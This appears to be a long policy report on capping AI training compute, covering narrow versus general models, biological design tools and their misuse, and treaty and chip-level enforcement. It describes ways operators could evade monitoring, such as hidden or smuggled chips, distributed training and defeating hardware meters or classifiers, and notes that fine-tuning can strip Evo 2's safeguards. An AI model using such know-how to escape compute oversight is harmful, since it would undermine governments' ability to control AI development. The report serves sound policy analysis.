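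Keep the Future Human says that AlphaFold used a hundred-thousandth as much compute as GPT-4. According to the database, that is roughly right for the first AlphaFold, which used 1.0 × 10^20 FLOP, but AlphaFold 3 used about one five-hundredth as much as GPT-4. Training compute for the series grew about fourfold a year between 2020 and 2024, and at that pace a new version would reach 10^24 FLOP around the end of 2026. Weather models have not shown the same growth. GenCast used a twenty-fifth as much compute as GraphCast, and its successor FGN still used less than half as much.

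Breadth seems to explain much of the difference in training compute between the systems in the table. According to Epoch AI, the leading protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text, use about ten times as much training compute as specialised models such as AlphaFold. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, Epoch AI's survey of 1,196 models, classes ESM3 and Evo 2 as general-purpose biology AI, a type of model that researchers adapt to many tasks. These two are the least narrow systems in the table and the only ones that exceed the cap.

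### Results in biology, weather and medicine

AlphaFold 2 became known in 2020 for its results at CASP, a contest in which teams predict the shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences. Laboratories have already measured these shapes but not yet published them, and independent judges compare the predictions with the measurements. AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's was 2.8 ångströms.

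Measuring a protein's structure in the laboratory can take months or years. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* counted about 213,000 experimentally measured structures in the main public archive, which was growing by 6.5% a year, and 214 million predicted ones in AlphaFold's database. AlphaFold gave biologists a thousand times as many structures to look up, and training it took a three-hundredth of the compute that the strictest caps allow. These structures are predictions rather than measurements, however, and a drug based on one still has to go through clinical trials.

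Weather forecasting offers a cleaner comparison because forecasts can soon be checked against the actual weather. GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours earlier, predicts the state six hours ahead, and repeats the step until it has a ten-day forecast. DeepMind compared it with the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, and GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of them. GenCast, which produces a range of possible forecasts, beat the Centre's equivalent system on 97% of 1,320 such combinations.

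Forecasters now use models of this kind in their daily work. The European Centre began running its own machine-learning model alongside its physics-based one in February 2025. The US National Hurricane Center consulted a version of FGN adapted to cyclones during that year's Atlantic hurricane season. In an early analysis, that version's average error when predicting a storm's position five days ahead was less than half that of the main American physics-based model.

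Evo 2's best-documented medical test concerns BRCA1, a gene in which some mutations greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. Doctors often find variants whose effect nobody knows. Brixi and colleagues used 3,893 single-letter changes that an earlier laboratory study had sorted by effect, of which 823 disabled the gene and 3,070 left it working at least partly. They trained a small classifier on Evo 2's internal representations of 80% of these variants and tested it on the other 20%. It scored 0.95, meaning that it would rate a randomly chosen variant from the first group as more likely to disable the gene than a randomly chosen variant from the second 95% of the time.

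Brixi and colleagues report that this beats earlier methods. However, they picked the part of the network and the length of DNA that scored best on the test variants, so the reported performance is probably somewhat too high. The result also comes from variants that a laboratory had already classified, not from patients.

*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* reports that ESM3's developers used it to generate working proteins very different from any known protein. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, the journal version of the Evo 2 paper, describes DNA designs that controlled which stretches of a chromosome are open to the cell's machinery. Experiments confirmed those designs, which the earlier version had checked only with other AI models.

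The evidence from patients is stronger for AI in breast cancer screening. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, published in 2025, radiologists either read mammograms in the usual way or had help from an AI system that sorted the images by risk and marked suspicious areas. With AI they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. Image models can take very little compute to train. U-Net, a 2015 network for outlining structures in medical images that became a standard design, took 5 × 10^16 FLOP to train, about a twenty-millionth of the cap.

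Narrow systems can also fail in ways that don't show up in their average scores. AlphaZero lost only six of 1,000 games against Stockfish, then the leading chess program. But in 2023 the amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human, by exploiting a blind spot that a computer search had found. Aguirre acknowledges such weaknesses in Keep the Future Human and attributes them to narrowness. He points to a design between fully narrow and fully general as a remedy, which would probably take more compute than a purely narrow one.

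### General-purpose models and the mathematics of 2026

A general-purpose AI model with extra training in mathematics has overtaken specialised systems on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Mathematics had looked like a good subject for narrow AI because a computer can check a formal proof. In 2024 DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's problems, which people had first translated into a formal language. The systems solved four of the six, a silver-medal score, but took up to three days on some of them. A year later DeepMind tested a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, that it had given extra training in mathematics. This version read the new problems in ordinary English and solved five of six within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours.

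Since then, AI has moved from school competitions to famous open problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward. Its computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, or roughly a century of agent time.

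The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force. Terence Tao discussed the proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026). Because of the dispute, it is unclear how much the agents' work depended on human ideas, but both teams relied on AI.

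On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. The model appears to be general-purpose, and OpenAI used it much as people use a chatbot.

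*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis by the LessWrong writer djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. It counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during the current wave of AI results, which is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. No narrow system has a comparable record in mathematics, and this is the best evidence that narrow AI cannot do everything general models do.

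The evidence in other subjects is more mixed. EvolutionaryScale writes that generalist models trained on varied data are outperforming specialist ones in many fields, though it was announcing its own generalist model at the time. In *BioFirewall* (2026), however, a screening tool built on a specialised protein model outperformed five general language models on the same 200 biological sequences. General models have no record in weather forecasting comparable to GraphCast's. Biology researchers use both kinds of model. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using large language models, almost as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold. This shows how common the tools are but doesn't measure how much each contributes.

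General models seem to have the advantage in tasks involving language, code or long chains of reasoning, while specialised models are competitive when the data are physical measurements, such as air pressure or the positions of atoms. The examples here fit that pattern, but there are too few head-to-head tests to show that it holds generally.

### What a cap would cost

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would not affect the weather models or U-Net, and AlphaFold's developers could still train a version with 24 times the compute used for AlphaFold 3. The clearest loss among specialised systems would be successors to ESM3 and Evo 2.

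Evo 2's predecessor, Evo 1, gives some idea of the size of that loss. Training it took 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/180 of the compute used for Evo 2. Brixi and colleagues had both models write DNA on the scale of a small bacterium's genome and checked how many of the resulting genes resembled known families. The share was 18% for Evo 1 and nearly 70% for Evo 2. Evo 2 also had an improved design and trained on 31 times as many tokens, so compute was not the only difference.

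The smaller version of Evo 2 would be legal under the cap because it used a tenth of the permitted compute. The full version did better on some tests, such as predicting how quickly cells break down different RNA messages, but the smaller one was good enough for Brixi and colleagues to use in many of their analyses. In Epoch AI's survey, the amount and quality of data seem to limit progress in biology more than compute does. If that is right, a cap would slow biological models less than it would slow chatbots. Still, in an earlier study, Epoch AI found that training compute for biological sequence models rose eight- to tenfold a year over six years.

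For general-purpose models, how much a cap would set back mathematics depends on when it begins. If the cap of 10^24 FLOP that Miotti proposed had begun in 2023, nobody outside the international consortium could have trained GPT-4's successors, and the mathematical results of 2026 would almost certainly not have been found yet. Under a cap that starts now and exempts existing models, as MIRI's would, mathematicians could keep using the models that produced those results but would lose whatever better models would have found. Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP might not have prevented any of the results, but nobody can check because the models' training compute is not public.

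An advocate of caps might answer that nobody dies if a theorem about fluids is proved ten years later, whereas better weather forecasts and cancer screening save lives now and need no large training runs. This is a strong reply for pure mathematics. It is weaker if the same reasoning ability would also speed up medicine or engineering, as the companies expect, and a list of proved theorems cannot show whether it would.

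#### Whether narrow systems depend on general ones

AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast did not need a chatbot for their training data. AlphaFold 2 learned from measured protein structures and databases of protein sequences. GraphCast learned from about 40 years of past weather, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had reconstructed with a physics-based model. Other narrow systems may need little compute only because they rely on general models that took a lot of compute to train.

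Many biology models build on other models. In Epoch AI's survey, 253 of the 1,196 are fine-tuned versions of an existing model, and 58 of those start from ESM-2, a protein language model from Meta. The largest ESM-2 took 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP to train, which is well within the cap. Biologists have also borrowed ideas, above all the transformer, the network design behind most language models, but that design is already published and would remain available under a cap.

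Narrow systems that need language or common sense rely more on general AI. OpenVLA, which controls robot arms in response to written instructions, builds on Llama 2-7B, a general language model that took 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Google made Med-PaLM 2, which answers medical questions, from PaLM 2, a general model that took 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, developers could still train OpenVLA from scratch, but they could make Med-PaLM 2 only by adapting a general model trained before the cap.

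General models also help write the software for narrow ones, and existing models could continue to do so. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre notes that current systems are already fairly good at understanding a request and working out what it requires. A world of Tool AI would therefore probably keep general models to interpret requests and use specialised ones to do the calculation.

### Biological design tools

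Biological design tools, which propose new proteins, genes or drug molecules, can be narrow, small and useful and still help somebody do serious harm. In 2022 the small company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported an exercise in which it set its drug-design software to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. The software, which was nowhere near the scale of a frontier model, proposed tens of thousands of them in less than six hours. Nobody made the molecules, and designing a poison is only one step towards using it.

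In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used Evo models to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the designs worked in the laboratory. Such viruses do not infect people and might one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* argues that society could reduce the emerging risks at several points, including the AI models, the screening of synthetic DNA and the surveillance of outbreaks. Training Evo 1, one of the models the researchers used, took about an eightieth of the compute that a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow.

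#### The threshold of 10^23 FLOP

President Biden's 2023 executive order took account of this by setting a second, lower reporting threshold for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". That threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold of 10^26. Developers of models above either threshold had the same reporting duties.

When Epoch AI examined the field soon afterwards, the model most clearly above the threshold was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model by Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap. Its training compute was about six times the threshold. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. ESM3 later reached 11 times the threshold. Evo 2, at more than 22 times, appeared in February 2025, the month after President Trump revoked the order.

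Epoch AI also found a loophole in the word "primarily". Galactica, a language model that Meta trained on scientific text, used more than 10^23 FLOP, but biological databases made up a minority of its training data, so the lower threshold probably did not apply. A general model could be trained with 10^25 FLOP on data that included all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences and still avoid both thresholds. It might match the smaller, purely biological models that had to report.

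Widely used models also fall below the 10^23 threshold, including ESM-2, AlphaFold 3 and the smaller version of Evo 2, which is 6% under it. Fine-tuning ESM-2 for a risky purpose adds very little compute. In the more recent survey, Epoch AI suggests that compute may matter even less for misuse than for biological capabilities in general. The threshold therefore identifies the largest biological models, which are not necessarily the most dangerous.

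#### Safeguards and their limits

Few developers of biological models report any protection against misuse. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 3.2% of the models in its survey, and for 1.4% excluding the leading general language models. Of those language models, 95% had documented safeguards. Part of the difference arises because universities make most biological models, while large companies make the general ones. Many biological models could do little harm, so a model without documented safeguards is not necessarily dangerous.

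Evo 2 is one of the exceptions. Its developers excluded from the training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, other animals and plants. In tests, the scores Evo 2 gave mutated proteins from human viruses did not correlate with how well the proteins function, and when testers tried to make it produce such proteins, the results were essentially random.

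But Brixi and colleagues also released Evo 2's weights, code and data, and they warn that further training on a specific task may get around the protection. Epoch AI says the same of any open model whose developers filtered its data. A cap on large training runs would not stop this further training. Even MIRI's separate limit on post-training, 10^23 FLOP, is slightly more compute than the smaller Evo 2 model used in all of its training.

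It is still uncertain how much danger these tools add. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) raises two open questions. The first is whether an open model adds marginal risk by letting an attacker do more than published sequences and ordinary search tools already allow. The second is whether anyone can verify biological designs and model capabilities, which are far harder to account for than the fissile material that nuclear inspectors track. The review recommends concentrating on threats that researchers can test, such as AI that helps people get past the checks on synthetic DNA orders, and warns against blanket restrictions on biological AI. The same models speed up the design of vaccines, antitoxins and diagnostic tests, which help defend against biological attack.

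#### Current policy

Existing laws mostly address general-purpose models. The European AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce biological risks, but each provider's evaluations are hard to compare with the others', according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*. A specialised tool can fall outside that requirement. Evo 2's training compute is less than a quarter of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and one forty-fourth of the threshold in the three American state laws.

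Recent proposals mostly focus on what a tool can do or who can use it. In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, published by the research organisation RAND, Lee (2026) sets out an "if-then" framework in which a tool that reaches a specified hazardous capability triggers a matching policy response. Governments can prepare the response in advance without guessing how much compute the capability will take. But the framework requires someone to test the tools, and in Epoch AI's survey, developers reported risk-related evaluations for only 2.3% of the models.

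Britain could go further and restrict access, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). The government would identify the riskiest tools, require their developers to assess them, and limit unrestricted use to researchers with relevant expertise. Under a milder option in the paper, officials would start by reviewing the published evidence and writing voluntary guidelines with industry. Restricting access would do more to keep dangerous tools from malicious users, but it would be hard to apply because 58% of models in the field come with open code for running them and 23% with open weights.

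*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on American biosecurity, treats general-purpose models, biological data, biological AI tools and DNA order screening as separate prevention problems. Only the first has much in common with the problem a compute cap is meant to solve. A government that adopted a cap would still need rules for small biological tools, even if nobody ever trained another large model.

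## How a cap is enforced

To enforce a cap, a government has to find out who owns enough chips to break it and what the owners are doing with them. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so most plans involve tracking the chips from the factory to the data centre. MIRI's draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, describes these steps in the most detail.

### From the factory to the declared site

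Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, according to Scher and colleagues, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Most AI chips probably come from two or three of its plants. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Monitors would therefore have few sites to watch outside China, which has an emerging supply chain of its own.

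Under the draft, monitors would track each new chip from production through testing and sale to installation at a declared site. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but any sale of chip-making machines would need the consent of both the United States and China. A chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a factory could keep supplying a country long after that country had left the agreement. States outside the agreement would normally get neither chips nor chip-making machines.

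Chips already in use are harder to track. Scher and colleagues argue that tracking them would matter even if new chips soon outnumbered them, because the danger depends on how many chips escape monitoring, not on their share of the world's total. Each country would therefore have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, bring it into a declared site, and send the international agency a register with locations and serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified that it had been destroyed.

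Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce, though MIRI thinks the agency might one day have to reduce the limit to eight. Chips count as one cluster if they are in one place, share a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work on a task together.

Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it is and accept monitoring, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a bigger site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Monitors would deal with the largest clusters first:

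| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Under monitoring by | Most useful ways to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Satellite images, sales records, inspections |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, interviews with technicians, inspections |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Owners' reports, interviews, payments for handing over chips |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Owners' reports, payments, undercover police work |

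The deadlines closely track the time each cluster would need for a forbidden run, so monitors should arrive just before a run started on the first day could finish. But two years is much longer than the 120 days in the treaty text, so countries would probably miss the legal deadline for their smallest clusters.

### Reports, inspections and penalties

At a declared site, the operator would report which jobs its chips were running. Inspectors could rerun some of the jobs to check the reports, and use cameras and meters for electricity and network traffic. If they still could not rule out forbidden training, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Developers planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would submit their code, data and compute estimate beforehand. The agency could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. A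 cap on the share of compute that goes to research, like the one in SB 27, would also need auditors to check how companies classify their work.

Permanent inspection is already normal in some industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors using simple methods could make an unapproved training run as hard to hide as a plane taking off in front of an air-traffic controller. This is plausible for declared sites, but inspectors would miss training runs at sites they don't know about.

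The draft allows "challenge inspections" of undeclared sites, an idea borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention. If there is credible evidence against a site, the country must open it within 24 hours, and officials may search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, but the United States and China must both approve every one, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on satellites, spies and informants. To encourage informants, the draft cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them and offers them and their families asylum.

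If the United States and China agree that a member has broken the rules, they can impose closer monitoring, make it give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows any member to sabotage or bomb facilities when there is credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence. The draft presumes that any unauthorised AI development above the training limits has this aim. A training run costing about a million dollars could therefore qualify, although the response would still have to be necessary and proportionate. The threat might deter a small state, but an attack on American or Chinese data centres would risk war between nuclear powers.

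A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making machines. MIRI admits that exit rules are hard to enforce and cites North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

### From a national order to an international agency

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes starting with the United States. The US government would first ask every company that is based there, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. It would urge other countries to do the same and warn that it may lift the pause if they refuse.

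Within about a year, US companies would have to register runs above 10^25 FLOP, and whoever holds the hardware would report its total computation to a US agency. Clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote supervisor, which Aguirre calls a "governor", to keep running. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. At first, operators would report to both their own government and the new agency. Later, the chips would report directly to the agency, and the limits it agreed with member states would become law in those states.

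MIRI would enforce a cap through on-site inspectors, while Aguirre would rely more on the hardware. He says the relevant chips already have the features needed for a first version of hardware enforcement. Scher and colleagues think the owners of today's chips could probably get around such features, so inspectors need physical access until better features exist.

### Controls built into the chips

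*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) compares enforcing a compute cap to collecting income tax. Employers withhold tax before paying wages, and auditors later look for anything missed. Chips that block use beyond their allowance would serve as the withholding, and inspections would serve as the audits. Al Ramiah and colleagues want both but concede that many of the hardware controls are not ready.

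The most detailed review of what is ready comes from Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which sorts 20 controls into four levels of readiness. These are some of the main ones:

| Control | What it does | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | People count the chips and check their use | Usable now |
| Cloud companies' records | Show who used how many chips, and for how long | Usable now |
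| Location check | Shows roughly where a chip is | Near-term, in software |
| Metering | The chip counts its operations and stops when its allowance runs out | Needs research |
| Signed training record | Proves which code, data and amount of compute produced a model | Needs research |
| Remote off switch | The chip stops unless an authority renews its licence | Needs research |
| Connection limit | The chip exchanges data at high speed only with approved chips | Speculative when built into the chip |
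| Joint approval | A run starts only if several governments sign | Speculative |

The ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work, and companies or intelligence agencies may have got further in secret.

#### Location checks

To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

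The US Congress is considering such checks to prevent smuggling, rather than to enforce a cap. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have some means of showing whether they had been diverted, such as location signals, inspections or statements from companies. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that it could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

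In November 2026 lawmakers were negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defence act. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the requirement in the March version would not take effect for a year and that the bill mentions only "periodic" audits. Rehman has no legal training, but the point about audits is sound, because an inspection is much less useful if the owner can predict it. Even a perfect location check would show only where a chip was, and enforcing a cap also requires knowing what the chip was doing.

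#### Metering and signed records

Metering would work like prepaid credit. A governor would license a set amount of computation, and the chip would stop after using it up unless it received a new licence. One design spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Ten thousand would take up about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Another design puts a separate supervising processor in a sealed case, which would be easier to protect but could slow the chip. Adapting the counters already in H100s would be cheaper, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the easiest to defeat.

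To create a signed training record, the developer would regularly save the model's weights and record which data it trained on next. An inspector could repeat a few segments of the training and check that they produced the same weights. Cryptographic signatures would show that nobody had changed the record later. Researchers have designed such schemes but have not yet proved them secure. The H100 can already be used to verify software running on one chip, but not a job spread across many chips, as every large training run is.

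Aguirre compares these controls with the security hardware in mobile phones, which generally works well. But phone hardware mostly protects the owner from thieves, whereas under a cap the owner may be the one trying to defeat the controls, with unlimited time and physical access. Ansari therefore recommends only that the hardware make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies, and that any tampering by a state leave traces inspectors can find.

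Developing the new chips would take 18 months to four years, by the estimate Ansari uses, and they would take another four years to become common. Scher and colleagues hope engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years, if officials already know where the chips are.

### How monitors could tell training from inference

Most caps allow inference, so monitors have to distinguish it from training on the same chips. The simplest physical method is for inspectors to connect the chips with slow cables. With the methods of 2025, chips exchanged far more data in training than in inference, so slow cables still let the owner serve customers but prevent efficient training of a large model.

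Monitors can also look for patterns in electricity use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on such measurements identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Even at that accuracy, most alarms could be false if forbidden training is rare. If 10 jobs out of 1,000 are training runs, and the classifier mislabels 5% of training runs and 5% of other jobs, it would probably catch nine or ten of the training runs but also raise about 50 false alarms, more than four-fifths of the total. Inspectors could use it to choose which jobs to examine, but it would be poor evidence for a penalty. The tests also used cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically measured how well the classifiers work against an operator trying to deceive them.

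An electricity meter alone cannot distinguish AI training from other computing, such as a climate simulation. Reinforcement learning makes this even harder because the model spends much of the run generating attempts, which looks like inference. Inspectors can check declared jobs more reliably if they can rerun them, because they do not have to infer the job from side effects such as power use.

Scher and colleagues note that it is much easier to check whether somebody is training a new model than to check what an existing one is used for. Their plan mostly avoids the harder task by exempting existing models. If that exemption became too risky, monitors would need to know what those models were used for, which would require far more intrusive checks.

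### Hidden chips, scattered training and outside states

Monitors cannot inspect chips they don't know about. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, a range that includes the figure Tavenner cites. With 4,500 chips as fast as an H100, 1% of Tavenner's figure, a developer could reach 10^24 FLOP in under three days. A government could also hide chips from its treaty partners. MIRI doubts that any government has a large secret data centre yet, and gives this as a reason to act soon.

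Chip tracking also works best when developers train a model in one place. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents, over ordinary internet connections. Such a model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^24 FLOP, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the frontier. Scattered training therefore threatens MIRI's low cap more than Aguirre's, since a run of 10^27 FLOP needs so many chips that large sites would be hard to avoid. MIRI would ban research into scattered training. While the largest runs still need scarce chips, governments can control them without controlling all computing. One sceptic whom Ansari cites disagrees, arguing that AI compute is simply distributed computing, and Ansari thinks the largest runs could become much harder to detect within a decade. Small clusters also become more important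 as better methods reduce the compute a capable model needs.

States outside the agreement could build their own chip industries. Ansari expects today's concentration of chip-making to end between 2032 and 2036. If work on the hardware controls began now and took six to eight years, the controls would become common between 2032 and 2034, when governments might be losing the power to require them. MIRI's inspectors would not have to wait for new chips, which is a strong argument for starting with inspections.

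### A national cap or a US-China agreement

A single country could enforce a cap mostly with existing tools. Cloud companies keep usage records and can refuse service, and a national regulator can fine companies and demand documents. But the regulator has little power over a company that trains its models abroad.

Ansari finds that the controls a treaty needs most are generally the least developed. The main exception is physical inspection, which suits a treaty and is usable now. National rules can rely on courts and on companies that mostly obey the law, while a treaty between rivals has to work even if each expects the other to cheat.

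Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether the United States would consider a pause, partly because China might carry on, according to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, an explainer by josefely (2026), concludes from game theory that a one-sided slowdown does not work. Lifland and colleagues nevertheless think it may be good for the United States to start alone. They argue that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. This effect would fade as Chinese companies caught up, so a national cap gains only limited time and works best as a step towards an agreement.

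Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two countries could make a pact without trust, as long as each was confident that the other was also constrained. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, similarly suggest that verification could let the two governments cooperate on a wider range of risks.

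But verification does not give China a reason to sign. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of "throttling" to win a deal that binds both countries. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official quoted in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would instead seek constraints on China's AI development and only "modest constraints" on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo expects the current talks to produce a way of managing crises, not limits on AI.

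An equal cap on new training would suit China better than McGuire's terms, because the United States would give up more of its lead. Under MIRI's plan, members could also keep buying chips while outsiders could not. That benefit would shrink as China learned to make its own chips, so China would have less reason to stay.

Even if China's central government complied, local officials might protect companies that brought jobs and prestige. During the campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, some local governments under-reported emissions until the central government sent its own inspection teams. China's civil nuclear industry is a more encouraging precedent because the IAEA inspects facilities there alongside Chinese regulators.

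### Objections about privacy and state power

Monitoring how chips are used can reveal customers' activities, trade secrets and personal data. Aguirre replies in Keep the Future Human that a cap would place requirements on only a few large companies. The chips could report how much they had computed without giving anyone access to models or data, and outsiders could examine the reporting software to confirm this. He still expects people to object.

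His reply does not cover MIRI's plan, under which foreign inspectors would see the code and data for medium-sized runs. Officials could also interview AI researchers and track where they work. MIRI would log the inspectors' access, forbid them to take data away, and use more automated checks at sensitive sites such as military data centres. Those safeguards would limit leaks, but the state would still be watching people because of their skills. But the 16-chip limit would keep almost all private computers out of the system.

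Remote off switches raise a separate concern, because the countries that make the chips could disable computers in countries that buy them. The IAEA has no such power over reactors. Some designers would require several governments to approve any use of the switch, but nobody has worked out the details. Critics also fear that large AI companies would shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals, or that an authoritarian government would use chip registers against its opponents.

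Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. They also note that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research. This is a good reply to somebody who expects superintelligence soon, but somebody who thinks it is distant or impossible would see a definite loss of privacy in exchange for protection from a danger that may never arise.

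## How AI capability can grow under a fixed cap

Even a perfectly enforced cap holds only training compute constant. Capability also depends on methods, data, later training and the computation a model uses when it runs, and all of these can keep improving. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. If algorithmic progress also cuts the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, the combined effect is the same as twelvefold growth in compute. A cap would stop the fourfold growth, a little over half of the total in orders of magnitude. If algorithmic progress were sixtyfold a year, the cap would stop only about a quarter of the total.

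### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Estimates of algorithmic progress compare models that perform equally well. If one model needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a test score, and a model released a year later needs 10^23 to reach the same score, the required compute has fallen tenfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to turn many comparisons into a yearly rate. Researchers can pick a score, plot the models that reached it with the least compute so far, and measure how steeply the line falls. Or they can write an equation that relates compute, release date and capability, and fit it to the data.

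*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of threefold to sixtyfold for the yearly reduction in required compute. The low figure comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 by Anson Ho and colleagues. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their result as a halving of the required pre-training compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3. According to Epoch AI, updated data widens the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

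The high figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft agreement. Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025. He took their training compute from Epoch AI's database and their capability from an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of 12 scores on the index, he drew a line through the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model.

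The 12 lines fell at very different rates. The compute needed fell twofold a year for a score of 50, 210-fold for a score of 25, and 30,000-fold for a score of 45. The median was 16-fold. The figure of 60 is rounded from an average of 57-fold, from which Scher excluded three lines that rested on only two models each. With equal weights for all 12 lines, the average would have been about 30-fold. Scher forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

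### Why the estimates differ so much

Some of the gap exists because the studies measured different things. Scher measured catch-up progress, the rate at which developers learn to reach an existing level of capability with less compute. Frontier progress, the rate at which better methods push the best models further, is harder to observe and may be slower. Developers who are catching up already know the level is attainable, and they can train on the outputs of the model that reached it first. Ho's study covered only pre-training, while Scher's figures also include gains from post-training.

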